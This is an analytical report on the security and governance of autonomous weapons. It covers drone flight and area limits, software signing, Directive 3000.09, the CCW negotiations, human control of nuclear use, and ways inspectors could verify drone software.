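Cutting a drone's flight time by 90% reduces the area it can reach by 99%. At 180 kilometres an hour, a drone can reach about 636,000 square kilometres in two and a half hours, but only about 6,400 in 15 minutes.

A short timer wouldn't work for a drone that needs hours to reach a distant port. The designer could instead keep the warhead unarmed until the drone's camera matches the ground to stored images of the target area. This might have prevented the explosion at the Rēzekne oil depot, if the software could distinguish the Latvian town from a Russian port. But more drones would arrive unarmed in fog or snow, and an unarmed drone can still hurt someone when it falls.

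The table compares these measures, along with red-team tests, against three failures.

| Safeguard | Forged update | False position | Misread target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed software and mission files | Blocks it unless the attacker has the key or got in before signing | No effect | No effect |
| Separate targeting computer | Protects the target list if updates can't reach it | No effect | No effect |
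| Varied software | Confines it to part of the fleet | Little effect | Helps if the models make different mistakes |
| Time and area limits in a separate circuit | Limits the damage | The timer still works, but the area limit may not | Limits how many civilians are within reach |
| Red-team tests before fielding | Can reveal a weak update system | Can show how far spoofing moves the drone | Can measure how often it happens |

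Signatures would have helped most against the attack on the Russian firmware supplier, provided the supplier kept the private key off the servers that the hackers reached. They would not have stopped the drones from straying into the Baltic states. None of the security measures would have changed how Patriot's computer classified the Tornado, because the computer was following its own overly broad criteria.

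Tests take the most work of any item in the table, because they go out of date. An army that updated its recognition model every month and repeated the 300-approach test described earlier after each update would need 3,600 approaches a year, or 18,000 if it also kept five versions.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest available, though an unpublicised revision could already have replaced parts of it.

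The 2023 text covers hacking fairly well. It lists cyberattack, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of weapon failure. Designers must match a weapon's security to the harm that an unintended engagement or outside interference could cause, and testers must try the weapon against "adaptive adversaries" using realistic countermeasures.

But the directive sets no maximum error rate, so outsiders have no number to test a weapon against. Designers have to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which the text distinguishes from the lowest possible risk. Accepting some risk is reasonable, since a weapon that never fired would be safe but would serve no purpose.

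Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures make it "substantially" different from the approved version. If a drone's owner retrains it every few weeks, whether it needs a new review depends heavily on how officials interpret "substantially".

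Before approving a weapon, the officials must also confirm that its owner can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast updates let the owner fix a flaw before an enemy exploits it again, but a bad update can also spread quickly, which makes signatures and repeat testing more important.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, but they still need security and testing. The directive allows their software to pick among targets in a specific group that an operator has selected, but a general class, such as every tank of one model, is too broad. An American drone that worked like the one that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia might qualify for this exemption, because people had chosen the petrol station and the software was apparently meant to choose only a tank within it.

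Some weapons are semi-autonomous only because their owners choose to use them that way. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which could plausibly attack on their own, though Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision. If a software setting enforces that restriction, an attacker might be able to remove it by altering the software. A physical barrier would be much harder to change remotely.

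The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, though a law summarised by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it will last.

The public sees much less of the review process. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it. According to Breaking Defense, no weapon had needed the senior review as of 2019. Both make it hard to judge how demanding the review is in practice.

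Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one as saying that a human is "always in the loop", but the policy's 2023 text requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, the United States has deliberately left that phrase vague because the right level depends on the situation.

Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the presidential order, warning that adversaries could cause incidents by manipulating systems the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. He asked what the Pentagon would do if the new directive shortened testing.

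The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) also describes a requirement in the same order to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that troops depend on. This could help protect against a supplier's bad update, but hackers would ignore the rule, and it might delay an urgent repair.

A Senate committee approved stricter rules in its draft defence bill that June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that autonomous weapons would have to record how they selected targets and let operators intervene or end an attack. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. These records would help investigators tell a hack from a fault. The bill relies on DOT&E, the shrinking test office, to check the weapons. Liang thought the bill's path through Congress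 was uncertain.

CSIS argues that the rules should treat the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets as part of the weapon. This would close a gap, because an intruder who changes coordinates in a planning system can make even a perfectly secure drone attack the wrong building.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

International rules contain little about the security of autonomous weapons. In 2019 the countries in the UN talks on these weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and data spoofing, and the risk that terrorists might obtain the weapons. A government can comply by considering these issues without acting on them. The principles aren't binding, and no inspector checks compliance.

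These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal.

At a UN arms conference in November 2026, a majority of governments wanted to begin negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an "instrument", and governments will decide later whether it should be binding.

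*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker in the final hours. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold favours a treaty and relied partly on accounts of closed meetings, but JURIST confirms the main result.

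The Swiss government called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, which asked the experts only for "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The experts now have to draft the instrument itself, but the United States or Russia can still prevent it from becoming binding.

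Support for a treaty is broad, though the numbers vary with the question. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' existing text. During the conference, it counted 98 that supported or were open to a binding agreement. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, gives the campaign's worldwide figure of 130 supporters. There are only about a dozen opponents, but they include countries with some of the most advanced weapons.

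Russia's legal argument is partly right, because the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians. But those laws don't specify how long a drone may search without a data link or how well its owner must protect it from hackers, and a new agreement could set rules for both.

The *Rolling text* (2025) from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems is provisional, and no part of it has consensus until all of it does. It describes the weapons as able to "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention. At a consultation before the March 2026 session, some participants complained that the latest draft had dropped wording on predictability, reliability and traceability, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Traceability would be particularly important after a suspected hack, because investigators would need to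 reconstruct what the weapon did.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to agree on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Their political statement did not define control or provide for inspections, and it covered only two of the nine nuclear-armed states.

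The United States put a related policy into law the following month. Its annual defence act says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the way crews validate messages from their commanders. It also protects the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy, so it gives outsiders no way to check a particular system.

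In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep these systems under human control. The full Assembly adopted it in December, but Assembly resolutions don't bind governments. The United States and Russia voted against it. American policy already requires a human decision to launch nuclear weapons, and the votes don't show that either country wants a machine to make that decision.

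The terms of the next US–China agreement are less clear. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Neither phrase mentions nuclear weapons, and because the agreement Bessent described is unwritten, a future government could easily dispute what it covered.

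The Senate's draft defence bill is more specific and would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang notes that the bill would still allow AI in nuclear targeting, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban.

### Does a human decision protect against false data?

Past accidents suggest that a human decision helps only if the person has something reliable to check the data against. People were in charge during the nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and also when Patriot crews and *Gettysburg* shot down friendly aircraft. All of these cases would have satisfied a rule requiring human control, so human control alone doesn't explain why only the nuclear alarms ended safely.

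The officers at NORAD in 1979 and Petrov in 1983 could compare the warning with other sensors. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had little to check and about a minute to decide. These are only a few famous cases, and anyone deciding on nuclear war has much stronger reasons to hesitate. Still, they suggest that time and independent information matter a great deal.

In the earlier missile-warning example, a third, independent sensor that detected no missiles lowered the estimated chance of a real attack from 49% to about 1%. A president would have full control either way, but the third sensor's reading would provide a much better reason to wait.

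Human control is still worth having because an automatic system could launch on a false warning before anyone had a chance to doubt it. A useful rule would go further and require officers to see data from at least two independent sources before any shared software combines it. They would also have to report when one source should have detected an attack but didn't.

Such a rule would reduce a country's risk of acting on a false alarm even if its rivals refused to adopt it. The main difficulty is that a missile from a nearby submarine might arrive before officers had resolved conflicting sensor readings, and a government that feared losing its weapons might not want to wait.

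### Ban, limits or security standards?

Campaigners want to prohibit at least some autonomous weapons. Edwards reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for a ban on those that target people and those that humans can't adequately understand, predict or control. A ban could prevent the worst fleet-wide failures by stopping armies from building the fleets. Security standards can't guarantee that, because a secure weapon might still misread its target.

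The strongest objection to a ban on autonomous weapons is that it would leave in use remotely operated drones, whose command links an enemy can attack. Some of these drones could also become autonomous with a software change, so a government might keep the software in reserve and install it when a war began. Campaigners can answer that a clear ban would still make open use politically damaging and discourage companies from selling the weapons.

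The ICRC recommends a narrower ban, covering unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limiting the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the situations in which they may be used, for instance by keeping them away from civilians. These limits would reduce harm from a hack, a fault or a careless commander, even if nobody foresaw the cause.

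Spoofing is the obvious problem with geographic limits. The drone that hit Rēzekne was probably meant for a lawful target in Russia, and a rule confining it there would have worked only if its navigation system had located it correctly. Armies also fight over towns, where keeping weapons away from civilians may rule out the attacks commanders most want to make. A government could address spoofing by requiring a separate timer and two independent position checks before a warhead arms.

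The third approach is to set security standards and leave the choice of weapons to governments. This fits the American preference for voluntary norms, and the standards could also cover remotely operated weapons. Engineers already know how to sign software, protect cryptographic keys and test for common flaws. A modest standard that Russia and the United States follow might protect more people than a binding ban they reject.

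Security standards can't stop a commander from choosing a civilian target, and they do little to prevent image-recognition errors. An army may ignore voluntary standards when it needs drones quickly. A mandatory standard would be more convincing if it set a maximum rate of wrongful attacks and required independent tests, although armies would probably resist publishing the results.

Of the three measures, limits built into hardware have the strongest case for reducing civilian harm from weapons that armies already use. They need to be combined with signed software and mission files, because even a perfect timer can't stop a weapon from striking a nearby school if it has been given the school's coordinates as a target. A ban on targeting people addresses a danger that neither of these can remove, which is that recognition software can't reliably tell whether a person is a civilian, a soldier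 or someone trying to surrender.

### How would anyone check?

Arms inspectors can count missiles and measure their size, but two drones that look identical may run different software. One might need an operator to approve every target, while the other attacks by itself. Even if an inspector sees the right version, the owner could install another a few minutes later.

Comparing hashes would help inspectors confirm that a drone contained an approved version of its software. But they would have to trust the device that read the software, and know that no other computer on board could override the software and that the approved version was safe. Reading the code to check its safety might reveal military secrets, and inspectors couldn't tell by reading a recognition model's weights whether it had a backdoor.

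Sampling can catch widespread cheating if inspectors can recognise it. If an owner has altered 50 of 500 drones, checking 20 at random gives about an 88% chance of finding at least one. The inspection can't detect changes made after the inspectors leave, even if the owner then alters all 500.

Some measures leave better evidence than others.

| Measure | Main cost | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
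| Signed files | Guarding keys and slower urgent changes | Whether a sample drone rejects an unsigned file |
| Separate targeting computer | Weight and less flexibility | The wiring of an inspected or captured drone |
| Varied software | Much more development and testing | Very little without access to the code |
| Hardware time limits | Shorter missions and missed targets | The timer circuit and supervised test flights |
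| Red-team tests | Skilled testers and repeated delays | Published methods and results |
| Ban on targeting people | Loss of a military option | Wreckage and attack patterns, with difficulty |
| Human control of nuclear use | Possibly a slower response | Almost nothing inside the command system |

Wreckage is often the best evidence available during a war. Ukrainian investigators have established that some Russian drones had no modem or antenna, and could use the same methods to look for a separate timer. Finding a timer in one drone wouldn't show that every drone had one, but repeatedly finding none would be good evidence that an army wasn't using timers.

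Governments could also let a neutral body check mission files after an accident without revealing the files beforehand. Before an attack, the owner would give the neutral body a hash of each file. The hash wouldn't disclose the target. If a drone then hit an early-warning radar, the owner could release the original file, and the neutral body could check that it matched the hash. This would prevent the owner from inventing an innocent file afterwards.

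A matching hash would support the owner's denial, but it would not prove that the owner had loaded the registered file into the drone. The owner could have registered an innocent file while secretly using another. Investigators would need the drone's own records to find out which file it carried, and the explosion might have destroyed them.
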